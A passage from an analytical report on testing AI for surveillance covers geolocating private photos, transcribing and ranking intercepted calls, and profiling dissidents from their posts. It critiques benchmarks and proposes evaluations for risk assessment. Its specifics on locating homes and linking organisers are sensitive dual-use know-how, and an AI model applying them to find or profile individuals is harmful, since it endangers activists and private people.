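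Hiding the signs is a better way to find out how much they matter. Wang and colleagues covered the main text in 120 pictures of Korean shopping and leisure districts. The two best models kept most of their accuracy within 1 km, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 23.3% to 17.5% and OpenAI's o3 from 16.7% to 15.8%. Some weaker models lost about half their accuracy.

### Specialised systems

Before language models, researchers built systems specifically for photo geolocation. Im2GPS (2008) searched a database of photographs with known locations and used the location of the closest match. PlaNet (2016) divided the world map into cells and trained a classifier to choose one. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) explains the weaknesses of both approaches. Matching against a database works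 well for landmarks but struggles worldwide because many places look alike. Smaller map cells give more precise answers, but many of them contain too few training photographs.

General models have caught up with some specialised ones. On Im2GPS3k, a set of 3,000 Flickr photographs, GPT-4.1 located 19.1% to within 1 km, compared with 14.1% for *SpotAgent* (2026), a small model trained to use tools for geolocation. Grainge and colleagues measured SpotAgent's base model at 4.3%, so 14.1% is still a large gain for a model of its size.

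Retrieval is still worth testing. *Pinpoint* (2026) retrieves likely matches from several sources and then reorders them. On OSV-5M, a worldwide set of street views, it reports beating the previous best method by 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points at naming the city, region and country. An agency could also search any street or drone imagery it has of the capital, so tests on public data may understate what the agency could do.

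### Measuring the error

The basic measure is the distance between the model's coordinates and the true ones, along the Earth's surface. Researchers usually report the share of pictures within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which roughly correspond to the right street, city, region, country and continent. Many also report a score based on the online game GeoGuessr, in which players guess where a street view is:

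Score = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the error in kilometres. Both Shi and colleagues and Zhang and Cheng use the constant 1492.7.

| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 km | 4,999.7 |
| 1 km | 4,996.7 |
| 25 km | 4,917 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 750 km | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | 937 |

Reducing an error from 750 km to 200 km adds about 1,350 points to a model's score, while reducing it from 1 km to 100 metres adds only three, but the second improvement matters more to someone looking for a home. In a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, it cuts the number of people living within the error radius from about 31,000 to about 310.

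Averages are also misleading. For Gemini 3 Flash, Shi and colleagues report a mean error of 521 km but a median of 9 km, because a few guesses landed on the wrong continent. Zhang and Cheng found a similar gap between mean and median in every model they tested. They suggest that a model either recognises a decisive clue or guesses from vague ones, which would explain why few errors are medium-sized. The shares of pictures placed within set distances of the true location are easier to interpret, provided that one of those distances is 100 metres or less.

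### What the benchmarks found

The share of pictures that models locate depends heavily on which pictures the testers chose. The table gives the best result in each test.

| Source | Pictures | Distance that counts as correct | Best model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Resembling social media posts | 1 km | GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 panoramas from large cities | 1 km | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
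| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary outdoor scenes | 1 km | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,080 Korean street views | 1 km | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | 0.1 km | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% |

The 61% is the most alarming figure, but about 85% of the pictures in that dataset contain text. Although the dataset has 1,000 pictures, the scores of all 25 models are whole percentages, which suggests that Grainge and colleagues tested the models on about 100 pictures. If so, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

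They also tested 500 generic street views from OSV-5M, and GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% within 100 km. That is surprisingly low, given that *Pinpoint* lists a simple baseline that named the right region for 39.4% of pictures in the same dataset, so another team should repeat the test. Zhang and Cheng's result for street views is much higher, partly because they took their panoramas within 10 km of the centres of populous cities. Each panorama also shows the view in four directions.

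The best model tested on KoreaGEO, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, placed only one in 28 pictures within 100 metres of where they were taken. The models were told that every picture came from South Korea, which should have made the task easier. Residential areas were among the hardest places to pinpoint, and tourist sights were the easiest.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced DoxBench, the closest test to the courtyard problem, in *Doxing via the Lens*. They took 500 photographs in California with their own iPhones, posing for many of them to imitate selfies and snapshots at home. An answer counted as correct if it was within 564 metres of the true location, the distance at which Californian law treats a location as "precise". A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which in a dense city would contain about 10,000 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7% of the photographs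 correctly and GPT-5 located 17.4%. Accuracy was on average 11 points lower for photographs of homes with no identifiable person than for photographs of people in public places, and another three points lower for photographs of a person at home.

Results for newer models mostly measure city-level accuracy. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which lets models move through street-level imagery, Gemini 3 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of 5 km. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on pictures without prominent landmarks. The best recent figure for street-level accuracy is the 26% from Shi and colleagues. They used a fast, cheap model, so a stronger one might well do better.

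### How people compare

Luo and colleagues gave DoxBench to 268 online workers who could search the web but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. The workers placed 6.0% of the pictures within 564 metres, about a third of Gemini's share. *GeoAgent* also reports a human baseline, with a median error of 996 km and the right city in 7.1% of cases. Neither baseline shows how a model compares with a trained investigator.

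Qian and colleagues' EarthWhere comes closest to an expert baseline, because a person has already located each of its 310 pictures from videos. This doesn't mean that experts are always right, since some of the video makers had hints and they probably don't publish many failures. But the best model placed only 6.4% of the Bilibili pictures that required coordinates within 1 km of the correct location. Skilled people with enough time could still locate many pictures that the models of 2025 could not.

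A fair comparison would give investigators and models the same unseen pictures, tools and time limit. To measure uplift, a separate group of investigators should do the task with the model's help.

### Why scores come out too high or too low

Landmarks inflate scores because a model can recognise them from memory. Shi and colleagues used software to discard pictures that seemed to show landmarks, and then people removed any that remained. They kept shop signs. These are fair evidence, though in one example three shop names were enough to identify a single development in Austin, Texas.

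Memorization is harder to rule out when the test pictures are already public. Of the 525 pictures in that benchmark, 479 come from existing datasets and 46 from the researchers' colleagues. Wang and colleagues tested for memorization by taking 270 new photographs in Seoul and comparing the models' accuracy on them with their accuracy on the 270 Street View images of the city in their own benchmark. Gemini placed 28.5% of the Street View images within 1 km of the correct location but 23.7% of the new photographs, possibly because it had seen Street View images in training. But o3 did better on the new photographs, placing 28.2% within 1 km compared with 23.3% of the Street View images. The new photographs were also sharper and had clearer text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorization.

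Information attached to a picture can also inflate the score. Testers should delete the GPS data, check that the file name doesn't mention the place, and score pictures with captions separately. When Wang and colleagues added captions that named the place or somewhere near it, Gemini's accuracy within 1 km rose from 15.9% to 56.5%. With vague captions it was 16.6%. An agency would certainly use captions, but the higher score mostly measures how well Gemini reads them.

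Counting refusals as failures understates what a model can do. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, o4-mini gave no usable location for 61% of pictures on average, mostly because it declined to answer, while GPT-4.1 always gave one. Scoring only the answered pictures can make a model look too capable. GPT-4o answered just 13% of DoxBench, and about 47% of those answers were within 564 metres, which looks far better than Gemini's result, but the pictures it answered were easier. When Luo and colleagues obtained answers for most of the pictures it had left unanswered, it placed only 11.6% of that group within the same distance. Testers should report the refusal rate separately and measure capability on pictures that every model answers.

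Street View images may also make the task too hard, because Google blurs number plates. Luo and colleagues found that models often used the style of number plates, and even rubbish bins, as clues. Testing models without tools can also understate their capability, although search doesn't always help. In EarthWhere, search raised the average score for naming street-level locations in the YouTube pictures from 72.2% to 76.9%. On panoramas where the model only had to choose the country, search reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.2%, perhaps because the pictures contained little worth searching for.

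### Regional bias

Models locate pictures much better in some regions than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search placed 65.6% of EarthWhere's YouTube pictures within 1 km of the correct location, but only 6.4% of the Bilibili pictures. The YouTube pictures are mostly from Europe and America, and the Bilibili ones are mostly from China. The percentages imply 63 correct out of 96 and 3 out of 47, so chance can't explain the gap. Qian and colleagues attribute it to regional bias in the models, but the Chinese pictures may also have been harder to locate. To separate these explanations, a tester would need pictures from both regions with similar numbers of signs and other clues.

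Models are also biased within countries. In KoreaGEO, they often placed pictures from other cities in Seoul. On average they put 37% of urban scenes within 20 km of the right place, compared with 14% of rural ones. The bias towards Seoul can make a model look more skilled than it is. On the new photographs from Seoul, the very small GPT-4.1 nano was within 20 km for 98.5%, compared with 89.6% for Gemini. Wang and colleagues explain that small models tend to guess Seoul whatever the picture shows.

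For police looking for protesters in the capital, this kind of error is worse than a random one because it would place people at the scene who had stayed home in a provincial town. Testers should therefore report what share of the pictures that a model places in the capital were really taken there.

### Altering the picture before posting it

Editing the most revealing clues out of a photograph makes it only a little harder to locate. In Shi and colleagues' test, this cut the share of photographs that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of their true location from 17.0% to 10.9%. Their method, GeoShift, instead replaces clues with ones that fit a similar-looking place elsewhere. In a picture of a ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, the flag and the place names on the signs so that the scene appeared to be in Sydney.

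| Defence | Model trying to locate the picture | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing clues | GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| GeoShift | GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| GeoCloak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3% | 13.8% |

GeoCloak, by Wu and colleagues, edits small clues such as street signs and, where needed, adds a faint pattern that disrupts how the model processes the image. Across all the models and methods tested, it reduced city-level accuracy from 41.2% to 9.9%. Two earlier defences that rely on such patterns alone reduced it to 19.7% and 24.5%. People also rated GeoCloak's pictures much higher for quality. Each picture takes about eight minutes and costs about 32 cents, so the method suits an activist posting one photograph better than someone posting a holiday album.

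These defences are weaker against someone who expects them. When Gemini 3 Flash was allowed three guesses, at least one was within 1 km of the true location for 9.0% of the pictures that GeoShift had altered. In about two-thirds of the cases where GeoShift failed, the model had detected contradictory clues. Several photographs of one place make the edits easier to detect, because separate edits may point to different cities. Shi and colleagues suggest giving all the photographs the same false location.

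False clues can also make a photograph much less useful to a journalist or a court. Someone who photographs police violence, for example, may have to choose between changing a street sign to hide the location and keeping the picture as evidence.

### A test for surveillance

A test for this use should start with new photographs of ordinary private scenes, such as kitchens, stairwells, courtyards and views from windows. Volunteers can take them in short-let flats or empty properties, so that nobody has to reveal their home address to a model. The tester should screen the pictures for personal data as usual. They should come from several countries, and from small towns and villages as well as capitals, and nobody should post them online before the test. The tester should run each model without tools, with web search, and with maps and street imagery.

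The model should give coordinates and a confidence score, or abstain. An answer would count as correct if it is within 100 metres of the true location, and results would also be reported for 1 km. The main result would be recall at 90% precision. The benchmark figures above don't measure this, because they count wild guesses and confident answers alike. The 3.5% of locations that were correct are of little use to an analyst who can't tell them from the rest.

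The test also needs several photographs from each person, perhaps in groups of one, five and twenty. If a model has a 3.5% chance of placing each picture within 100 metres, and the chances are independent, it will correctly place at least one of twenty pictures about 51% of the time. The chance would be much lower for twenty pictures of the same bare kitchen, because they all lack the same clues. It could be higher for a varied set, since a tram in one picture and a school badge in another may together fit only one neighbourhood. The tester should show the model the whole group at once and score whether it finds where the person lives.

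Police may also have a list of candidate addresses. If they suspect the forty members of the students' union, an answer 800 metres off fails the 100-metre test but may still identify the only member who lives nearby. A second task should therefore ask the model to choose among forty addresses, and then among several thousand. Some lists should omit the right address, to measure how often the model would send police to a wrong one.

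Finally, the tester should record the cost. Shi and colleagues spent about $95 to run Gemini 3 Flash on 525 pictures, or 18 cents each. At that price, 5,000 photographs of the march would cost about $900. Most of the remaining expense would be paying officers to check the answers.

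## Testing the analysis of intercepted calls and messages

Suppose the government in the invented case has intercepted phone calls as well as its month of messages. A language model can read the messages as they are, but a call usually goes first through several programs that transcribe the speech, identify the language, translate it and recognise the speakers. More software then pulls out names and events, ranks the calls for an analyst, and summarises them or answers questions about them. Researchers have a standard measure for almost every stage, but they mostly test the stages separately.

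### Getting the words right

The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and added words (I). If the correct transcript has N words:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose an organiser says "um, meet at the bridge on Saturday", which is seven words. A transcript that drops "um" and one that turns "bridge" into "fridge" both have a word error rate of 14%, but only the second loses the meeting place.

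Error rates depend heavily on the kind of speech. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 873 role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents for *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. The table's noisy recordings come from *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) and its Arabic from *Almieyar* (2026). The Ghanaian languages come from *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026), which used only 50 samples per dataset.

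| Speech | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played English calls | Best of 12 open-weight models | 8.3% |
| English in noisy places | A Greek-English recogniser | 14.2% |
| Greek in noisy places | The same | 25.9% |
| Levantine Arabic | GPT-4o-transcribe | 33.6% |
| Levantine Arabic | Whisper Large v3 | 53.5% |
| Dagbani, Ewe and Twi | A specialised model for each | 54–75% |

The error rates behind these averages differ widely between groups of speakers. The best model on the English calls got 4.7% of words wrong for Australians and 11.1% for Scots. Whisper Large v2's error rate ranged from 9.3% for Australians to 33.0% for Indians. Error rates also depend on how a long call is divided. Beck and colleagues found that Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 10.7% when people had marked where each utterance began and ended, but 42.9% when software cut the calls into 30-second pieces.

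Noise mostly produces wrong words in transcripts rather than gaps. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, added noise to clean recordings. In the noisier condition, the error rate was 10.6%, and 93% of the errors were substitutions. An analyst who sees a gap may replay the call, but a wrong word that fits the sentence gives no sign of an error.

Some transcription errors in Arabic are only differences in spelling. On Levantine speech, GPT-4o-transcribe had a word error rate of 33.6% but a character error rate of 14.5%, so many of its wrong words were nearly right. *Sada-ASR* (2026) reports that its recogniser performed worse than a rival on Lebanese speech mostly because it wrote Lebanese words in their standard Arabic forms. This would matter little to an analyst who reads Arabic, but a keyword search for the dialect form might miss the call.

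Names and numbers are often the most useful words to an analyst. According to *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), a call sign such as "fourteen twelve" on American police radio shows which area an officer patrols. Models get names and numbers wrong especially often. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), most models had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) reports a separate error rate for samples that contain names, but this rate counts every word in those samples, so a system could get every name wrong and still score fairly well. Testers should therefore score names, numbers, places and code words separately from other words.

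### Languages, translation and voices

Testers of language identification software usually report how often it picks the right language. This measure works badly for people who switch languages during a call. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on recordings that mixed two languages. When only English was selected, some systems removed the other language almost every time, while others kept it. If an organiser switches to Kurdish for the sensitive part of a call, a system that removes the other language could produce a fluent English transcript with that part missing.

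Translation scores such as BLEU count the short sequences of words that a machine's translation shares with a human one. They reward overall similarity, so a translation can score well even if it omits a "not". For surveillance, a better measure is the share of important statements whose meaning the translation preserves, as judged by someone who speaks both languages.

The standard measure in speaker recognition is the equal error rate, which is as poor a guide to large searches here as in authorship verification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run speaker recognition tests since 1996, therefore also uses a cost that takes account of how rare true matches are:

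Cost = C_miss · P_miss · π + C_FA · P_FA · (1 − π)

P_miss and P_FA are the rates of missed and false matches, the two C terms are the penalties for each, and π is the assumed share of comparisons that are true matches. NIST has often set π at around 1%, but a tester modeling bulk interception can set it much lower.

One misidentified voice can also distort the map of who knows whom. *Graph2Speak* (2020), a study of speaker identification in criminal investigations, gives an example where mistaking one speaker for another adds three false links to that map. The study therefore scores whole conversations as well as single voices. If software identifies each voice correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it identifies both speakers correctly in only 81% of two-person calls.

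Speaker tests can be too easy if researchers discard the difficult voices. For *DG^VoiC* (2026), two fraud investigators grouped 121 real call-centre recordings by speaker. The study kept only the 56 on which both confidently agreed. This makes the ground truth more reliable but probably also removes the voices that are hardest for software to tell apart.

### From transcripts to leads

Testers report precision and recall for the extraction of names and events. They should run the extraction software on machine transcripts as well as perfect ones, because the software can't find a name that the speech recogniser has transcribed as a common noun.

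The natural measure for ranking is recall within a fixed reading load, meaning the share of relevant calls that appear among those an analyst has time to read. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls are relevant and an analyst can read 50 a day. If 12 of the 20 are among the first 50, recall is 60% for a day's reading. The same software could look excellent on a measure that counts the relevant calls in the top 1,000, but the analyst will never open most of those.

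Summaries and answers should be scored on how many of the important facts they include and how many of their claims the recording supports. The questions should include some that the calls don't answer, to test whether the model marks them as unanswerable or makes up an answer.

Coded speech is hardest to test because a transcript may have every word right and still not show what the speakers mean. If two organisers have agreed that "the cake is ready" means the banners are finished, no single call reveals this. A model would have to detect from several calls that no one ever eats the cake, or that the same people mention it before every march. Word error rate doesn't measure the ability to interpret slang and allusion that Just Security attributes to language models.

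### How errors combine

Suppose a key phrase survives transcription 90% of the time and translation 90% of the time, and the ranking software then flags it 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chain catches this share of relevant calls:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.69

Almost a third of the relevant calls are lost, although no stage fails more than 15% of the time.

A mumbled sentence on a bad line can cause several stages to fail on the same call. If the tester measures each stage on the same calls but gives it perfect input, the true share of calls that all three stages handle correctly could be from 65%, if no two stages fail on the same call, to 85%, if the failures overlap as much as possible. If each stage instead receives the real output of the one before, the three rates multiply to the true figure without assuming that failures are independent.

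The agency is more likely to catch an organiser who mentions the meeting in more than one call. Over three calls, the chance of catching the organiser at least once is 97% if the chance of detection in each call is independent of the others. But the errors may be linked. If the name of the square where they meet is missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, the recogniser may get it wrong in all three calls. A tester should therefore report the share of people found as well as the share of calls.

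### Models that take audio directly

Some newer models accept audio and can answer a question about a call without first producing a transcript. When separate programs transcribe and analyse a call, the first normally passes on only one version of each sentence, so if it transcribes "bridge" as "fridge", the later programs can't recover the original word. A model that works from the sound can use the rest of the conversation to decide between the two. It can also use tone, pauses and laughter, which a transcript usually omits. An older method keeps several possible transcripts and searches all of them, which recovers some of the lost words but not the tone.

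Giving a model audio directly doesn't help if it can't understand the speech. The Ghanaian tests compared specialised speech recognisers with Gemma, a family of general models from Google. On Dagbani, the specialised model had error rates of 56% and 75% on two datasets, while Gemma 4 had 97% and 98%. The tests measured only transcription, but a model that gets nearly every word wrong is unlikely to answer questions about the speech well.

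To find out whether direct audio helps, the tester should ask a system that processes audio directly and one that works from transcripts the same questions about the same calls. Even if the direct system does better, an agency may still want a transcript, because an analyst can check a line of text against the recording much faster than they can check an unexplained answer.

### Words nobody said

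Word error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. In the Ghanaian tests, an earlier Gemma model reached 337% on Bible recordings in Twi. Wrong and missing words together can't exceed 100%, so the model must have written more than two extra words for every word spoken.

An analyst would notice that at once, so a single invented sentence in a fluent transcript is more dangerous. Suppose Ben tells a friend he will bring the bottles, meaning water, and the summary says he offered to bring petrol bombs. The extraction software adds this to Ben's profile, and the ranking software moves his calls to the top of the list. Ben can't correct the record, since he doesn't know anyone recorded the call. Because real threats are rare, even one such invention per 10,000 calls could produce more false accusations than real leads.

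The best protection against errors is a fluent speaker who listens to the original. But +972 Magazine reports that Israeli commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepted material in machine translation without knowing Arabic or waiting for the army's language centres. A reader who doesn't know Arabic can't detect an invented sentence. Testers should therefore link every claim in a summary to a few seconds of audio, have a fluent listener check it, and report false accusations against named people separately from harmless mistakes.

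### The closest public tests

MATERIAL, a programme that IARPA launched in 2017, comes closest to the whole chain. Its systems took a query in English and searched speech and text in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, Tagalog and Somali. They also had to produce English summaries, from which a reader who didn't know the language could judge whether a document was relevant. MATERIAL scored the search with this formula:

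Score = 1 − P_miss − β · P_FA

Here β is a large weight that reflects how far irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones. If β is 40, a system that misses 30% of relevant documents and returns 1% of irrelevant ones scores only 0.30. The systems in the programme predate ChatGPT, and the programme didn't require them to identify speakers or answer questions across many calls.

*Graph2Speak* uses data from the ROXANNE project, which staged calls that are much more like the ones police intercept. A police partner wrote a screenplay about drugs, money and meetings, and project members acted it out in Czech, Russian, Vietnamese, German and English. The dataset has 24 speakers, 100 calls and 155 minutes of speech, which is too small to measure a low false alarm rate.

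NIST tests speaker, language and speech recognition separately. None of these public tests measures whether a frontier model can turn the raw audio of many calls into a ranked list, a summary and answers. An outsider could estimate performance on the whole task by combining results from the separate stages, but the estimate would be weak because the languages, recordings and models differ so much.

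### A test built from acted calls

A tester could fill this gap without intercepting real calls or messages by having actors play the residents of an invented city, a few of whom are organising a march. The actors would improvise around a plot, as Beck and colleagues' speakers did, and use fictional but plausible names. Improvisation matters because, as *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) points out, clean studio recordings may lack the hesitations and language switching of everyday speech.

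About 2,000 calls of three minutes each would total 100 hours, which is less than Beck and colleagues recorded. If 200 of the calls are relevant, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some organisers would agree on code words in private before recording and give the list to the tester. Other callers would plan a wedding, give instructions for a school play or talk about the month of March. The languages should include a dialect without standard spelling, and some callers should switch between two languages.

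Some actors should use two phones, and some should share one. The test could also borrow from *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), which compares a voice on a telephone with the same voice in a simulated police interview. The actors know who spoke in each call, so the tester doesn't have to drop the difficult voices.

Synthetic calls can supply the large number of innocent conversations needed to measure false alarms. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used synthetic dialogues for a different purpose. GPT-4o wrote them and synthetic voices read them, so the correct text was known in advance. The speech recognition software it tested made more errors in dialogues about self-harm than in most other categories, so error rates may depend on the topic. The tester should also make some relevant calls synthetic, because otherwise a system could score well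 by telling human voices from artificial ones.

The tester would first run the whole chain on raw audio, then repeat the run, each time replacing one stage's output with a human version. If recall rises from 60% to 80% when the system gets a human translation, translation is the main weakness. In a separate run, the tester would give the audio directly to a model that accepts it. The tester would report recall within the first 100 calls, the share of organisers found, the number of innocent people named, and the number of unsupported claims about them. Linguists should do the same task in a fixed number of hours, with and without the system, to measure how much the system helps them.

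### What is known about the Israeli model

The joint investigation into the Israeli army's model appeared in March 2025. Davies and Abraham (2025) wrote the Guardian's version, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. Other outlets reprinted it, but the reprints aren't independent confirmation.

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture that his team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". He explained that existing models could process standard Arabic but not spoken dialects. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed on the record that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

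The rest of the account depends on anonymous sources. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed and was still in training in the second half of 2024. One said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic. The reporters couldn't establish whether the army had deployed the model. Sources also said that smaller models were already being used to transcribe and translate calls and to find people whose words suggested "troublemaking", and that these tools had increased arrests. The army declined to answer specific questions and said it uses a rigorous process to ensure accuracy.

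According to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, three sources from the same unit described a cloud archive that lets officers replay Palestinians' mobile calls. The account also cites leaked Microsoft files, which suggest that much of the unit's sensitive data may be in Dutch and Irish data centres.

There is therefore strong evidence that the army built such a model, but weaker evidence of its effects. None of the evidence includes an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the smaller models' transcripts or translations are wrong.

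### What is known about American agencies

In the United States, the firmest evidence comes from court-approved rules. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, describes new NSA procedures that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in 2023. They let machines "identify, curate, label, or organize" messages collected under Section 702 without this counting as a search. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that automatically processes these messages as they arrive. The note suggests that these tools resemble a search engine with a language model, but this is an inference from heavily redacted descriptions.

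Officials have confirmed only a general interest in using AI on such material. In August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA's deputy director said the agency had used forms of AI for many years and wanted "access to all the models". He said a human would always have to check the models' output, but didn't name the ones in use. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) discusses 2024 guidance on how intelligence agencies may acquire and use such models. The guidance shows that the agencies were preparing for these models, but not what they did with them.

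The Spokesman-Review repeats a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but refused to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. This isn't evidence that the NSA has used the technology on the classified material. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, but not that it applied the model to intercepted messages. The NSA didn't respond to Axios.

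A classified court opinion of 17 March 2026 is also sometimes cited as evidence of AI use. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), the opinion found that agencies had avoided oversight by using "filtering tools" to narrow Section 702 data without formally searching for a target. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the FBI, NSA and CIA all had such tools. A filter can be much simpler than a language model, so the opinion is stronger evidence of a legal loophole than of AI use. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains that surveillance can continue until the court's certifications expire in March 2027.

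Faiza Patel, who wrote the Just Security analysis, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans, because the models can search without an identifier. The law review note argues that there is less reason to worry, because information inside a machine can't intrude on anyone's privacy until the machine shows it to someone or acts on it, and the court still treats those steps as searches.

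The note gives too little weight to errors. If transcription and translation count as processing, software can perform them on everyone's calls before an analyst gives any reason to look. A mistake at that stage stays in the index. When an analyst later makes a lawful search for a suspect, the results may include the call of a stranger whose name the software transcribed incorrectly.

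## Testing the identification and tracking of dissidents

By this stage, the government in the invented case may have identified the owners of some of the accounts, found the courtyard's address and transcribed the calls. It still has to work out who organised the march, who knows whom and which records belong to the same person, and keep the answers up to date. Public tests cover reading opinions and personal details much better than the later steps.

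### Supporters, opponents and everyone else

Stance detection means classifying a text as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a target, such as a policy, a leader or a march. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 30 teams classified Arabic tweets on topics that were missing from the training data. On tweets about women driving, the winning system had an average F1 of 0.90 over the supporting and opposing classes. Its average over all three classes was only 0.66, which implies an F1 of about 0.20 for neutral tweets.

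The most common mistake was attributing an opinion to someone who had expressed none. Systems classified headlines, factual reports and rhetorical questions as support or opposition. In the invented case, this mistake would affect people who posted the time of the march or complained about the traffic.

The competition penalized systems only lightly for assigning a side to neutral tweets, because it ranked teams only on the supporting and opposing classes. Only about one in ten of the tweets on women driving was neutral, whereas nearly all the messages sent in a whole city over a month would be. A test for surveillance should therefore contain mostly neutral material and report how often the system assigns a side to people who haven't taken one.

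The difficulty also depends on the topic. On tweets about electric cars and a new school calendar, the best system scored 0.94 without the neutral class and 0.88 with it. But some teams had help that an agency wouldn't have. One adjusted its answers to fit the published number of tweets in each class, whereas an agency doesn't know in advance how many opponents it has. The winning team on the topic of women driving used leaderboard scores to work out what kind of mistakes it was making.

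### Irony, code words and new slogans

Many critics in the Arabic tweets expressed their opposition through lavish praise, mock congratulations or prayers of thanks. Systems trained to detect positive and negative words often classified them as supporters. Such systems may also mistake a loyal citizen for a protester if the citizen repeats a protest slogan to make fun of it.

People also disguise what they write. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested three recent models on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, 45% of which contained coded language. Without a guide to types of code, the models classified 79–82% of posts correctly and found 48–62% of the coded expressions. A guide to eleven types raised these figures to 83–84% and 59–66%. But with the guide, the share of expressions marked by GPT-5.4 that were actually coded fell from 79% to 71%.

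Coded language is much rarer outside such test sets. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps. In the title's example, the Chinese for "not tasty" sounds like "newspaper eat" when said quickly. They found coded language in only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews (0.35%), compared with 12% of the reviews in their test dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews with 67% precision. If these figures cover the whole dataset and the error rates stay the same, its precision on ordinary restaurant reviews would be about 5%.

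Users replace code words once outsiders recognise them, so a score based on last year's slogans goes out of date. Firoozfar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on posts linked to some keywords and tested them on posts linked to others. The better classifier was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every post uncoded. A tester can directly measure how much accuracy falls as slogans change by giving a system the slogans in use up to a certain date and scoring it on messages from the following months.

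### From posts to a personal profile

An agency usually wants to know about a person rather than a post. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes. GPT-4 was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It placed one commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. Even after a commercial tool removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 got about 55% of locations right.

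These percentages cover only details that a human reader could also infer. The researchers read each profile and recorded what they could tell with reasonable certainty, and these records became the answer key. The key contains 1,066 answers, about two per person out of a possible eight. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful readers, and a complete profile of an average user would be much harder to produce.

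AutoProfiler, the system in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divides profiling among four AI agents that plan, collect posts, extract details and resolve contradictions. The table shows its results on SynthPAI's invented people alongside GPT-4's original results on real Reddit users. The datasets differ, so a gap between the first column and the others doesn't measure progress.

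| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit users | AutoProfiler with GPT-4, invented users | AutoProfiler with GPT-5, invented users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
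| Income | 62.5% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

Running Staab and colleagues' simpler method on the same invented people gives a fairer measure of what the agents add. With GPT-5, that method got 84.5% of locations right, only five points below AutoProfiler, but 78.2% of occupations, 19 points below.

On real Twitter accounts with names and places masked, 82–91% of the attributes that AutoProfiler inferred were correct, depending on the model and the kind of user. For public figures, however, another copy of GPT-4 judged the answers, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it was judging. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly named 85–92% of verified public figures from their inferred profiles, depending on which of five older models had built the profiles, and 95% when GPT-5 had built them. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about these people in training, so the result is weak evidence of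 whether it could identify an unknown organiser.

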